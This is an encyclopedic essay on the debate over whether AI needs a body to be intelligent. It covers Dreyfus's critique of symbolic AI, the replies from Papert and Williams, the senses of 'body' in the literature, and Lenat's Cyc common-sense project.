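# Can a machine without a human-like body be intelligent? The 1990s debate over embodiment and artificial intelligence

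## What was in dispute

The debate over embodiment and artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether a machine needs a body, and what sort of body, to be intelligent or to understand the world as people do. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus opened it in the 1960s. By the 1990s it had drawn in computer scientists, roboticists, other philosophers and a sociologist, and it has returned in the 2020s over language models, the neural networks that learn by predicting text. In the 1990s the debate was about one kind of machine, a computer that stores descriptions of things as symbols and applies rules to them. The question was whether a computer with only these descriptions could ever understand a chair, a joke or a story the way people do, having sat down tired, laughed at the wrong moment and been children.

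### Symbols, rules and a kite

Researchers call this way of building machines symbolic AI, or "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), the philosopher John Haugeland's name for it. It dominated the field from the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that launched AI until the early 1980s. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, describes its theory of intelligence. On this theory, thinking is information processing, in which a system takes something in, works on it and responds. To work on information, the system needs to represent it internally with symbols, which are arbitrary in the way words are (the word "dog" doesn't look like a dog). Formal rules then operate on the symbols by their form alone. A program that handles the symbol "dog" correctly does so without any insight into dogs, and it would run just as well if its programmer had typed "G47" in place of "dog" throughout.

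Such a program typically had two parts. The knowledge base was a long list of statements about some subject, and the inference engine was a fairly simple program that drew conclusions from them. Given that the pen is on the desk and that the pen is matte black, the engine derives that the matte black pen is on the desk. Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, names "disembodiment" as one of the working assumptions behind this research, meaning that one can study thinking, and the knowledge it draws on, largely apart from the details of perception and movement. The assumption is modest, since people who held it could still accept that a finished robot would need eyes. They reasoned that creatures with different senses and limbs would each connect the concept of a pen to actual pens in their own way, so researchers could work out the concepts first and leave that connection,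 called grounding, for later.

In the early 1970s Eugene Charniak, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to get a program to answer questions about children's stories. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, used one of these stories to explain what went wrong. It is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet go to the store for presents. Janet decides on a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite. She says, "He will make you take it back."

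Four-year-olds easily understand that "it" is the new kite. A program that chose the kite mentioned closest to the pronoun would wrongly pick the one Jack already owns. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, told a version of the same story in *27.1 Demons*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, and raised further questions. He asked how a listener knows that "it" is a kite at all, and whether "take it back" means taking the thing away from Jack or returning it to the shop. Answering these questions requires knowing that guests bring presents to birthday parties, that shops accept returns, and that a second kite disappoints a child in a way that a second bar of chocolate does not. None of this is in the story, and hardly anyone has ever had to say it.

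The common-sense knowledge problem is the difficulty of giving a computer the everyday background understanding that people take for granted. Charniak (1972), in *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, recognised the problem and proposed a model that would answer questions by relating a story to background knowledge of the real world. He set out to explain how that knowledge is organised and how it enters into understanding the story. A program needs a large amount of such knowledge, and it also has to tell which parts apply. In an example from Collins (2008), *The New Orthodoxy*, one rule is to bring a bottle of wine to a dinner party and another is to buy one at a restaurant. A program then needs a further rule to tell it whether it is at a party or a restaurant, and a rule for applying that rule.

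Four people recur in the dispute, and each would have explained the kite problem differently. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, thought the missing knowledge was large but finite, and from 1984 he led a project called Cyc to enter it by hand. Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT and later at Berkeley, held that the background was a practical skill that creatures with bodies have and cannot fully state, rather than a collection of facts. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave up on stored descriptions and built mobile robots that responded directly to what they sensed. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, wanted to know how a machine could be brought up among people. *Embedded or embodied?* (Collins, 1996), his review of the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book on computers, takes its title from the choice as he saw it, between being embedded in a society and having a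 body.

### What counts as a body

People who debated whether intelligence requires a body meant very different things by "body". Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, counted six notions of embodiment in the research literature. Four senses of "body" matter for this debate, and they do not exactly match his.

In the weakest sense of the word, a body is any hardware. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier wrote in 1999 that intelligence needs "a physical instantiation, a body", and Ziemke points out that if physical existence is the only requirement, chairs and tables meet it too. One formal definition that he discusses requires only that a thing and its surroundings be able to disturb one another. A granite outcrop in the Antarctic meets this definition, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the flow of the wind. Every computer has a body in this sense, so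 nobody in the dispute had reason to deny that AI needs one.

A more demanding sense of embodiment requires sensors and motors. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, made embodiment one of the marks of his approach. His robots have bodies, act in the world and get immediate feedback through their own sensations. This might matter for intelligence, and not just for getting about, because a body changes which problems there are to solve. Kirsh illustrates this with grasping. Engineers used to think that to pick something up, a robot must compute the object's three-dimensional shape, the final position of every finger joint and the path of each joint. But a robot whose hand yields to what it touches need only send its palm to the object's rough centre and close on contact, because the fingers bend to fit the object. The knowledge needed for grasping therefore depends on the hand.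 The boundary of this sense is blurry, though. Ziemke declines to treat it as a separate notion because he finds it hard to say what distinguishes a sensor from any other channel of influence, and a keyboard is an awkward case.

Another question was whether the body had to be human-shaped. The details of a creature's form can reduce the thinking it has to do, as a robot built in the 1990s to imitate crickets showed. It ran on wheels and looked nothing like an insect, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears, and that spacing cut the processing it needed to respond to the right sound frequencies. Dreyfus made a much larger claim of this kind about people. In a 1996 passage that Ziemke quotes, he says nothing is more alien to human life than a network with no up and down, no front and back, no inside and outside, and that the odds against such a network generalising as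 people do are overwhelming. On this view, the network would have to be put in a humanoid robot. Ziemke observes that this still leaves open which differences in bodily form matter, and why.

Finally, some writers meant the body as a person lives it. This sense comes from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition of Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, which describes experience from the point of view of the person having it. In this view, people experience their bodies less as objects with a shape than through hunger, tiredness, reach, learned skills and the possibility of being hurt. They experience a chair as somewhere to rest. The closest sense on Ziemke's list comes from biology. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that a living system continually produces its own components, whereas the process that produces a car or a robot has nothing to do with its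 upkeep. A humanoid robot could have arms, cameras and excellent balance and still have nothing at stake in staying upright.

### Four claims

These senses lead to at least four claims about bodies and minds, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from shifting between them.

The general claim is that nothing can be intelligent without some body that senses and acts. Kirsh offers an argument that points this way. He imagines an angel that cannot see or move but knows every truth about stacking blocks and will answer any question on the subject. The angel's statements fix only how its terms, such as "supports", relate to one another. In general, many arrangements of objects would make all the statements true, some of them ridiculous, and logic alone cannot single out the one the angel means. Translating "supports" into English helps only if the English word already has a meaning, so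 something has to ground the words. But the argument does not establish that the grounding must come through the angel's own senses and actions. It might come through the English speakers whose word the angel borrows.

The human-likeness claim is narrower. It holds that nothing can have human-like understanding without a human-like body. One can accept it and reject the general claim. The computer scientist Stan Franklin, another writer Ziemke quotes, was willing to call software with no ordinary body intelligent, provided it acted on its own in some environment. Someone who agrees with Franklin about a program that dispatches ambulances can also agree with Dreyfus that the program will never know what a chair is to a person with sore feet. One can also coherently accept the general claim and reject the narrower one. A roboticist might insist that any intelligence needs sensors and motors,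 but think that cameras and wheels are enough for understanding people.

The acquisition claim is that one needs a body to come to understand the world, even if not to keep or use that understanding afterwards. A woman who loses all movement at forty still knows what stairs are, but she also still has a living human body. A machine could provide a clearer case. Suppose a humanoid robot spent twenty years among furniture and stairs, and an engineer then copied its memory into a computer with no limbs. Someone who thinks the copy still understands chairs can hold the acquisition claim while denying the human-likeness claim. Kirsh's survey of the field describes a related separation among researchers. The builders of Soar, a program meant as a single architecture for all thinking, made learning central to their theory but were content to study thought apart from perception and movement.

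According to the collective claim, a community must have bodies to create a language's meanings, but a single member can learn those meanings without having the same kind of body. The word "chair" exists because most people have knees and get tired. Someone born without legs still learns it, mainly from talk, and may use it as well as anyone. Collins's "social embodiment thesis", which he thinks nobody disputes, is that the bodily form of a species shapes its way of being in the world, and with it the language. His "minimal embodiment thesis" is that an individual whose body differs greatly from the norm can share nearly all of that way of being through language. The minimum might include a brain, a larynx and ears, or equivalents, though he leaves the list open. Anyone who holds this view rejects the acquisition claim for any body richer than that minimum, but keeps much of what Dreyfus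 thought about where meaning comes from.

Even the participants were unsure who held which view. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, argued that Dreyfus had never criticised all possible forms of AI. Collins (2007), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, which went online ahead of the printed exchange, admitted that he had read Dreyfus as making a general point about bodies and intelligence, and said he had taken the titles of Dreyfus's papers at face value. Collins added that if Selinger was right, his own position was closer to Dreyfus's than he had thought. The two main antagonists had argued for more than ten years and were still unsure how far they disagreed, which suggests how loosely everyone had been using "body".

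### What counts as intelligent

"Intelligent" was no better defined. It can mean performing tasks that call for intelligence when people do them, or it can mean understanding things as people do. The British mathematician Alan Turing chose performance. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* set aside the question of whether machines can think, arguing that a survey of how people use the words could not settle it. The paper replaced the question with an imitation game, in which a judge questions hidden respondents and has to tell the machine from the human. Symbolic AI researchers were divided. According to Brey, some, such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, wanted their programs to go through the same steps as human thought, while others, such as Minsky, wanted to find general properties of intelligence whether or not people's minds worked that way. Brooks refused to define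 the word and settled for "the sort of stuff that humans do, pretty much all the time".

Collins separates three aims: building useful devices, reproducing human thought in order to understand it, and matching human performance by whatever means. He draws a comparison with pulling. You can learn what pulling is from a tractor, though it has a diesel engine and wheels, but you cannot learn from it how people use their muscles. On this view, the tractor's lack of arms does not count against it as a puller.

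What counts as evidence depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means performance, then one bodiless machine that does the tasks refutes the general claim that intelligence requires a body, and the question is one for engineers. If it means human-like understanding, someone who thinks a body is necessary can accept that the machine does the tasks and still deny that anything like human understanding lies behind its performance. To their credit, Dreyfus and Collins did not rely on that reply. Both thought the lack of understanding would show up as failure at the tasks. Collins predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test until someone found a way to embed it in social life.

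### Turing's choice

Turing had thought about bodies before he proposed his test. In his 1948 paper "Intelligent Machinery", he imagined building a thinking machine by replacing a man part by part, with television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers for the senses and the voice. The paper, which Brooks retells, was not published until long after Turing's death. Turing called the project a "tremendous undertaking" and noted that the machine would have "no contact with food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people. He came close to saying that sensors and motors are not enough to give a machine a lived body.

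Turing then considered what a machine without all this equipment might do. One possibility was learning languages, but this seemed to him to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". He preferred games and cryptanalysis (codebreaking) because they need little contact with the outside world.

Brooks takes this as an argument that a machine would need a body, at least to learn languages. The quoted words are a more cautious judgement of what was practical in 1948. They concern learning a language, so they are closest to the acquisition claim and have no bearing on whether a bodiless machine could play chess intelligently. Turing plainly thought one could. Brooks's larger complaint is that researchers then took up chess and searched through possible moves and replies, a method that suited their computers, and that choices forced on the field by early limits on equipment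 came to be treated as principles about the nature of thought. By 1958 there were four chess programs to compare, and between them they had played six games.

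## Dreyfus's argument that intelligence needs a body, 1965–1979

Chess programs were among Dreyfus's first targets. In December 1965, in a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he described the field as having stalled after some quick successes, and he compared its researchers to alchemists. He thought people process information in ways that digital computers cannot. The body became central to his argument in September 1967, when the *Review of Metaphysics* published his "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent". Dreyfus (1972) gave the full version over three chapters of *What Computers Can't Do*. New editions followed in 1979 and in 1992, when he restated his argument to address newer machines. Susser (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Body*, notes that the main text hardly changed.

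Dreyfus argued that people recognise things with the help of a vague expectation of the whole, and that this expectation is part of the body's skills. In his view, a digital computer has to start from definite details, so it cannot recognise things as people do. He thought this kind of recognition was basic to all intelligent behaviour, so he applied the conclusion to much more than seeing and hearing.

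### Expecting the whole first

Computers of the 1960s were bad at recognising speech. The usual method was to measure several features of a sound, treat the measurements as coordinates, and divide the resulting space into blocks, one for each sound. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist whom Dreyfus quotes at length, reported that this worked for somewhere between 20 and 100 distinct sounds. Beyond that, the blocks were too small and crowded for a machine to separate. Listeners also hear the same sound waves as different phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) depending on the meaning they expect. If so, the features of a sound alone cannot determine which phoneme it was.

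Dreyfus concluded that people recognise things by first sensing the whole, which partly shapes how they perceive the details, rather than by checking off traits. A musical note gets its value from the melody it belongs to. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who takes the apple for wax, and like moisture to someone who takes it for fresh fruit.

Dreyfus took his account of this expectation from Husserl, who distinguished two "horizons". The outer horizon is the background of a situation, which people ignore without ruling it out, so that anything in it can still become important. The inner horizon is what they expect of an object beyond the part in view. Someone looking at the front of a house sees a house with some sort of back, and fills in the details later if they need to.

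The process is easiest to notice when it goes wrong. If you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, Dreyfus writes, your first sip tastes like neither water nor milk, and you naturally want to spit it out. If you hit on the right idea fast enough, you recognise the milk and can then tell whether it is fresh, sour or skimmed. Dreyfus anticipates the objection that the drinker could not know to try "milk" rather than "gasoline" unless some neutral features of the liquid pointed that way. He answers that the drinker is in the middle of a meal, which has already narrowed down what the liquid could be. He adds that people do sometimes try the wrong idea, find that nothing makes sense, and start again.

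In this respect the drinker is rather like a computer, because Dreyfus agreed that a program could try one hypothesis after another and keep the best fit. He thought the difference was that the program tests definite hypotheses against fixed data, whereas for the drinker both the taste and the expectation are unsettled, and each shapes the other. This may well be a true description of what drinking the wrong thing is like, but his critics concentrated on whether a machine has to work that way to identify milk.

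### What the body contributes

The argument so far does not require a body. Husserl placed these expectations in consciousness, and Dreyfus objected that this made them too much like a program, since they would then exist apart from the experiences they organise. He preferred Merleau-Ponty's view that they belong to the body. On this view, when people catch a rhythm, the body is ready for the next beat, and nobody can state that readiness as a rule separate from the act of anticipating. Learning to drive or dance is another example. Beginners follow rules slowly and awkwardly, then at some point hand control over to the body. Dreyfus thought that the learner had by then acquired a flexible skill that had never consisted of rules, whereas the usual assumption was that the rules kept running unconsciously.

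He counted perception among these skills. To feel silk, a person has to learn to move the hand in a certain way and to expect certain sensations. Before that, the person has only a confused impression. Seeing also involves learned activity, such as focusing and finding the right distance.

Dreyfus credited the body with three functions that he thought no digital program had:

1. **Partly indeterminate anticipation.** This is the inner horizon again. The drinker expects something like water without having a list of acceptable tastes. Dreyfus took care to distinguish this from the two things he thought a program could do, which were to expect one of several fully specified alternatives or to expect nothing in particular.
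2. **The global character of the anticipation.** It gives the details their meaning, and the details in turn make it up. No beat is syncopated all by itself. It is syncopated only within a rhythm, and the rhythm is nothing over and above the way the beats hang together.
3. **Transfer between senses and between limbs.** A person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, with a foot or even by looking. A computer, he thought, would need one list of traits for how the thing looks, another for how it feels, and a procedure for comparing the two.

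Dreyfus used a robot then under construction at MIT as a test case. Minsky's group was building a mechanical arm and hand with a television camera for an eye, and had got a simple version to pick up blocks. The program located the block and the arm in the same space and calculated how to bring them together. Dreyfus argued that people reach for things differently. A spot on the ear and a spot on the back may be close together in space, yet you cannot scratch your back by stretching a little further from the position you use for your ear. You reach each spot in its own way, with no sense of having worked out a path. These jumps between positions were a serious obstacle for the programmer, and each extra joint made the calculation longer. Dreyfus repeated a rumour that a more elaborate arm, which Minsky had built by 1965, had still never moved under a program's control. He also thought machines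 had poor prospects in any skill with a time limit, such as ping-pong, where they would have to finish calculating before the ball arrived.

To describe what people do instead, Dreyfus borrowed an example that Merleau-Ponty and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had used. A blind man who runs his hand along his cane notices its weight and smoothness. When he walks with it, he notices none of that, nor the changing pressure on his palm. He is aware of the things the cane touches, and the cane has in effect become part of his body.

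Dreyfus also had to explain how anyone could acquire such a skill without doing geometry at some level. He imagined someone who waves a hand about at random, happens to touch something, and finds that this satisfies a need. They can then repeat whatever they did, and the only principle they have to follow is "Do that again". He supposed that people build up their skills in this way, and that perhaps they learn language like this too.

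### The limits of a digital computer, and a concession

A digital computer represents everything in separate, definite states. Dreyfus inferred that a piece of information is either explicitly there for the machine or not there at all, so the machine has no horizons and must put a whole together from parts defined independently beforehand. He said the argument also applied to a programmed computer "on wheels which can operate manipulators". Dreyfus therefore did not think that a digital computer with cameras and motors would have a body in the sense he meant, although his 1967 title seems to tell engineers to give their computers bodies.

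Dreyfus conceded that a machine could have a body. He wrote that whether artificial intelligence is possible depends on whether there can be an artificial embodied agent, and he assumed there was no reason in principle why people could not build one "if one used components sufficiently like those which make up a human being". He recommended partnerships between people and digital computers in the short run, and only in the long run "nondigital automata" that would be in a situation, as people are. Oettinger, who wrote the preface, found it curious that a philosopher ended up seeing computers as limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body".

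### Needs and relevance

In the remaining chapters, Dreyfus makes a different argument, based on relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past results and the jockey. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have quarrelled with the owner. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quotes, extended the example by imagining that the jockey's mother had died the day before. A bettor who reads the obituary and knows that the jockey is easily upset sees that the death matters. A program might store the same fact, along with the general truth that people do less than their best after a bereavement. But nobody would have filed that truth under horse racing, since it bears on countless other things. If the program retrieves everything about the jockey, including that his second cousin has become dogcatcher in another city, it must work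 out whether each fact affects the race. It can never finish checking everything, but if it leaves facts out, it will sometimes miss one that a person would have caught.

Taylor's explanation was that people's concerns shape what they notice from the start, so they do not first collect facts and then select among them. Someone who cares about winning already notices whatever threatens it. A man who has fallen among thugs and fears for his life immediately sees a bulge in a pocket as a menace. Dreyfus then argued that such concerns come, directly or indirectly, from the needs of the body.

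Not everyone agreed that intelligence depends on needs. N. S. Sutherland, a British experimental psychologist, had listed hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain as drives that evolution built into people, and thought one could imagine an intelligent system with none of them. An engineer might instead accept that goals matter and program in a list of objectives, each with a weight. Dreyfus replied that a program consults such a list at set points, whereas a person's concerns constantly shape what they notice. His more fundamental objection was that human needs are not definite enough to list.

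He owed this idea to the philosopher Samuel Todes. People who feel a need often do not know what they need. They search restlessly and find out when something satisfies them. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and he then sees himself as having lacked her all along. Dreyfus thought something similar happens to whole communities. Scientific revolutions, as the historian Thomas Kuhn described them, change which facts count. The arrival of Christianity did this too, by making heroism suspect as a form of pride. Dreyfus held that a digital machine could not simulate needs that begin vague and become definite through living, because it only ever passes from one definite state to another.

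This argument is the one in the book that is most plausibly about having a body, but not all of its examples are bodily. Hunger is plainly bodily and love partly so, while Kuhn's scientists change what they find relevant without any change in their physical needs. The argument supports the view that an intelligent agent must care about things in a way that nobody can fix in advance. This requires more than a list of goals, but it might require less than a human body. Dreyfus also remarked that a Martian on Earth who shared no human purposes would be as lost as the computer. The Martian presumably has a body but lacks our concerns, so the example favours the human-likeness claim over the general claim.

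### Four kinds of intelligent activity

To say where programs would succeed and where they would fail, Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | What it is like | Examples | Suitable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and situation do not matter; people learn by repetition | Word games based on last letters; word-by-word translation with a mechanical dictionary | Decision tree, list search, template |
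| II. Simple formal | Meanings are fully explicit; people learn by rule | Tic-tac-toe; proving theorems where a mechanical procedure exists; reading a typed page | Algorithm |
| III. Complex formal | Like area II in principle, but with too many possibilities to go through | Chess and go; proving theorems where no mechanical procedure exists | Search, with rules of thumb for dropping unpromising lines |
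| IV. Nonformal | Depends on meaning and situation that nobody has made explicit; people learn from clear examples | Riddles; translating a natural language; recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |

Dreyfus placed translation proper in area IV, where he held that programs must fail in principle to reproduce adult behaviour directly. He put chess outside that area because he thought it "in principle reproducible but in fact intractable", and he said that how far programs could go with it was an empirical question. He expected trouble because programmers could not search everything and would borrow shortcuts from human players, and those shortcuts depend on the sense of the whole board that belongs to area IV. He divided theorem proving between two areas, depending on whether a mechanical procedure existed.

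This makes the embodiment argument harder to refute with a chess program than people often suppose. But Dreyfus also cited the failures to produce a chess champion, prove any interesting theorem and translate languages as evidence that AI was near its limits. Because he had used failure at chess as evidence, the later success of chess programs counts against him, at least as a forecaster.

Dreyfus also limited his claims in a way that mattered a great deal later. He said he was arguing only against programming a computer with intelligence already full-grown, like Athena born from the head of Zeus. He thought the question of whether a "child computer" could start with simple responses and learn its way up went beyond the psychology and computing of the day. He doubted that it could, because the psychologist Jean Piaget's studies of children suggested that learning already requires the abilities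 in question. Oddly, although the table lists area IV as something people learn from examples, the only machines Dreyfus discusses at length follow rules written by their programmers.

### Papert's reply

Before the book appeared, Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered Dreyfus's two earlier papers in a rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968). Dreyfus nevertheless thanks Papert in the book as one of the readers without whom it would have been "easier to dismiss".

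Papert's strongest reply concerned the robot. Dreyfus had written in 1967 that it took minutes to pick up a block. Papert replied that the slowness came from the camera, a type the team had chosen because it made programs easy to write and change, and that the time had fallen tenfold while Dreyfus's article was in press. He treated the question of whether a mechanical arm could move fast enough to meet a ball as routine engineering, to which Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty were irrelevant. The same robot had already caught a ball that somebody threw to it. The ping-pong example had begun as Papert's own joke, and Dreyfus kept it in his book but dropped the claim that the robot took minutes.

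Papert also attacked the inference that computers cannot use a vague expectation of the whole because they work on definite data. In 1967 Dreyfus had said it was "hard to imagine" how a program could use such an expectation. Papert called this the unthinkable fallacy, which is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot think of it. As an example of parts that depend on one another, he gave the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown is settled before the other, yet it is easy to find that x is 100 and y is 1. He added that every good two-pass assembler uses an incomplete picture of a whole to determine its parts. An assembler translates a programmer's instructions into machine code. An instruction near the top may refer to something further down whose address depends on everything in between, so the assembler goes through once to work out the addresses and again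 to fill them in.

These examples refute the 1967 sentence as Dreyfus wrote it, but they work less well against his milk example. In the equations, what x and y are and how they are related is fixed from the start and only their values are missing, whereas Dreyfus's drinker does not yet know what the elements are. In the matching passage of the book, Dreyfus no longer appeals to what is hard to imagine. He argues that a computer could at best test hypotheses against fixed data, and that this is far from what people do. Papert's answer to this was that the issue is whether a program does the job, which it may do in a quite different way. The book has no convincing reply beyond the record of failures, which Papert thought meant little because they came from small experiments on small machines, often with undiscovered bugs.

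Two more of Papert's objections are convincing. Dreyfus asked how a definite process could give rise to an experience of indefiniteness, and Papert answered that one might as well ask how small nerve cells give rise to an experience of largeness. He said that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate receptors in his retina. We can learn little about the mechanism of thinking from how it feels. On the horse race, he pointed out that a machine that leaves out some factors will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human, but so will any other human. He called overlooking this the superhuman human fallacy. His point does not remove the relevance problem, since people find unusual relevant facts far more efficiently than the programs of the time could, but it shows that a machine need not find every one.

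Papert also embarrassed Dreyfus over games. Dreyfus's 1965 paper had put checkers with tic-tac-toe among the simple formal games, partly because a program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert calculated that with five possible moves a turn, looking twenty moves ahead gives more possibilities than there are microseconds in a year. In the book, Dreyfus puts checkers in area III with chess, and treats Arthur Samuel's checkers program as a partial success for rules of thumb there. While the 1967 article was at the printer's, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT beat Dreyfus himself. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and he protested, correctly, that he had been describing the state of the art at the time, not making a prediction. Papert wondered whether Dreyfus would say the same about his other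 statements of what computers cannot do.

### How much of the argument is about bodies

Papert observed that Dreyfus had two accounts of what makes people special, their bodies and their uniquely human ways of processing information, and said he would concentrate on the second. His reply, the longest early response to Dreyfus's paper, therefore barely discussed bodies, apart from a discussion of ping-pong. That was a fair choice, because most of Dreyfus's argument does not depend on the body.

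The claim that people grasp wholes before details came from Gestalt psychologists, who studied how perception organises itself, and from Husserl, whose account did not rely on the body. The claim that a computer must begin with definite details is about programs that apply rules to data, and it is equally true or false of a program with a robot body and one without. Only the step between them, that the expectation is a bodily skill, concerns the body. Dreyfus supported this step with the examples of dancing, feeling silk and using a cane, which plainly involve the body. He also needed it to hold for translating a sentence or following a story, but there he offered little beyond the suggestion that language is "perhaps" a skill of the same sort.

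The recognition argument would give very little reason to doubt the intelligence of a machine that had no body and did not work by applying rules to definite details. Dreyfus also relies on the observation that the only creatures known to use language and recognise complex patterns have bodies. But one kind of creature is not enough evidence to determine which of its features are necessary for those abilities.

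"Do that again" is open to a similar doubt, because a machine can store a movement that worked and repeat it without using geometry. Dreyfus could fairly say that a recorded movement is useless when the block is somewhere else, and that a skill adapts. But then his argument depends on adapting to new cases, and he had not shown that only a living body can do that.

### Williams and the cost of the concession

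Bernard Williams, a Cambridge philosopher, questioned Dreyfus's argument about the body when he reviewed *What Computers Can't Do* in The New York Review of Books in November 1973. Dreyfus had asked what would follow if the "higher", logical forms of intelligence were derived from and guided by "lower", bodily ones. Williams called the expressions "derived from" and "guided by" "sheer bluff" until somebody did the analytical work of explaining how the lower forms gave rise to the higher ones and guided them.

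His main complaint was that Dreyfus had treated two different sorts of thing as one. Solving hard problems more or less consists in telling the essential from the inessential, so to say that machines can't do this is to say that they fail, without explaining why. By contrast, a machine may well be unable to experience a problem suddenly reorganising itself around a promising idea, but Dreyfus had not shown that it would need to. The same criticism applies to the milk example, since the disorientation at the first sip is part of what it is like to be a drinker, and a device could identify liquids without it.

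Williams then suggested that even if a machine must have the whole human world or none of it, it might still reproduce the intelligence of an animal with almost no culture, which he thought would itself be a triumph for the field. It might also manage a recognisable fragment of human intelligence. Dreyfus seemed to regard the idea of a fragment as nonsense, but Williams thought it would take experiments on animals and on partial abilities to find out.

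The most damaging objection concerned the artificial embodied agent. If people can construct one, and not merely grow it from ready-made living tissue, then they understand how its physical structure produces its behaviour. The structure is probably what counts, and the material may not matter, so there seems to be no reason why a digital computer could not model it. Dreyfus had accepted that a digital machine can simulate any analogue one whose input and output stand in a precise mathematical relation. He replied that such a relation exists only at the physical level, and that at the level of meaning the human world does not divide into separate inputs and outputs. But he had also admitted that a digital program for processing the physical inputs was an intelligible idea, though it would need an "incredibly complex" formal description that nobody had found. Simulation therefore seems difficult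 rather than impossible. Dreyfus could still have argued that intelligence needs a body by insisting that the simulation include a body and a world for it to act in, but he would then have given up the claim that digital computers are the wrong kind of machine.

In an exchange printed in The New York Review of Books in June 1974, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote in Dreyfus's defence that the brain might not consist of separable working parts. Its processes might blend into one another in a way that no digital machine could simulate, even in principle. Williams did not rule this out, but he asked whether anyone could make an artificial organism if so, and got no answer.

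Dreyfus replied that he had explicitly not offered the proof of impossibility that Williams attacked. He said he had found a pattern, in which programs succeed where the relevant facts reduce to a few clear alternatives and fail where they do not. A translator needs to know the sizes of books and pens to see that the pen in "The book is in the pen" is a playpen, though in a James Bond film it might be a fountain pen. Terry Winograd's program at MIT could talk sensibly about a display of cubes and pyramids because that little world had nothing else in it. When Charniak attempted children's stories, the source of the kite example, he immediately had to deal with owning, giving and wanting. Intelligence "is not a piecemeal affair", Dreyfus wrote, and a machine with no concept of needing or giving would be less intelligent than an idiot who can do sums. He also had support from James Lighthill,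 an applied mathematician who had surveyed the field for Britain's research council and found the work encouraging in narrow specialities but wholly discouraging about general-purpose programs.

This was an accurate account of the programs of 1974, and it held up better than the optimists' claims. But Dreyfus's letter does not mention the body. He now said that the programs lacked the human context, and he left open whether a machine would need arms and legs to acquire it.

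Williams apologised for having spoken of a proof, but maintained that the arguments were mostly of a kind that could not show anything relevant. He also noted that Dreyfus had again ignored the simpler organisms. Susser found the same gap four decades later. He accepts Dreyfus's critique and thinks it rules out artificial human intelligence, but he wanted to learn from Dreyfus's work what sort of body a non-human intelligence would need. Dreyfus took the human body so much for granted that Susser could not tell from his work what a person, a dog and an octopus have in common.

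## Common sense, neural networks and the restated argument, 1984–1992

Douglas Lenat agreed with Dreyfus that the programs of the 1970s lacked the background people take for granted, but he thought people could write it down. He and his colleague Mary Shepherd built Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Dreyfus thought the project was doomed and argued this at length in 1992, in a new introduction to his old book. By then he also had to decide what he thought of neural networks, which learn from examples and so didn't fit his earlier picture of a computer as a machine that follows rules somebody has written.

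### Entering common sense by hand

Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules of thumb, often worked well within their subject but failed absurdly outside it. Lenat wanted to fix this. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and concludes that the car has measles. Edward Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to build the first expert systems.

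Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described each early entry as a frame, a sort of form with labelled blanks called slots. The frame for irrigating recorded that it was a kind of transporting, that it moved water to the ground, and that it helped the recipients, plants, to grow. The frame for raining had the same values. In the frame for teaching, the recipients were students, and teaching helped them to learn. The team wanted the program to line up the slots and find the analogy between teaching students and watering plants, so that knowledge of one subject could suggest entries for another. The same method would also pair juries with doughnuts because both come in twelves, a match the team joked was of little use.

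The work was slow, partly because ordinary sentences are more ambiguous than they look. Lenat's team found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes, a family of diving birds, have small wings. The wings might be small in absolute size, for instance, or small relative to the rest of the bird. The intended meaning was that grebes' wings are smaller relative to their bodies than those of other water birds. The team gave each meaning its own kind of slot.

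According to *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), the knowledge base had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written assertions by 1995, after about a hundred person-years of work. Among them were the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Frames had turned out to be awkward for facts such as Austin's being between Dallas and San Antonio, so the team had moved to an extended form of predicate logic. It had also stopped attaching numerical probabilities to assertions, and instead treated each one as true by default within a stated context. For example, it is true by default that you can see people's noses and not their hearts, but this is false during heart surgery.

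### Learning to read

Lenat expected people to type in only enough knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. He thought no program could start by reading, and his example was the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". As with the kite, the reader has to already have the knowledge that settles who "they" are. A program without that knowledge can't read the sentences properly, so it can't learn the knowledge from them. Lenat had also written two programs, AM and Eurisko, that made discoveries in mathematics and other fields but eventually stopped finding new ones, and he blamed how little knowledge they had started with.

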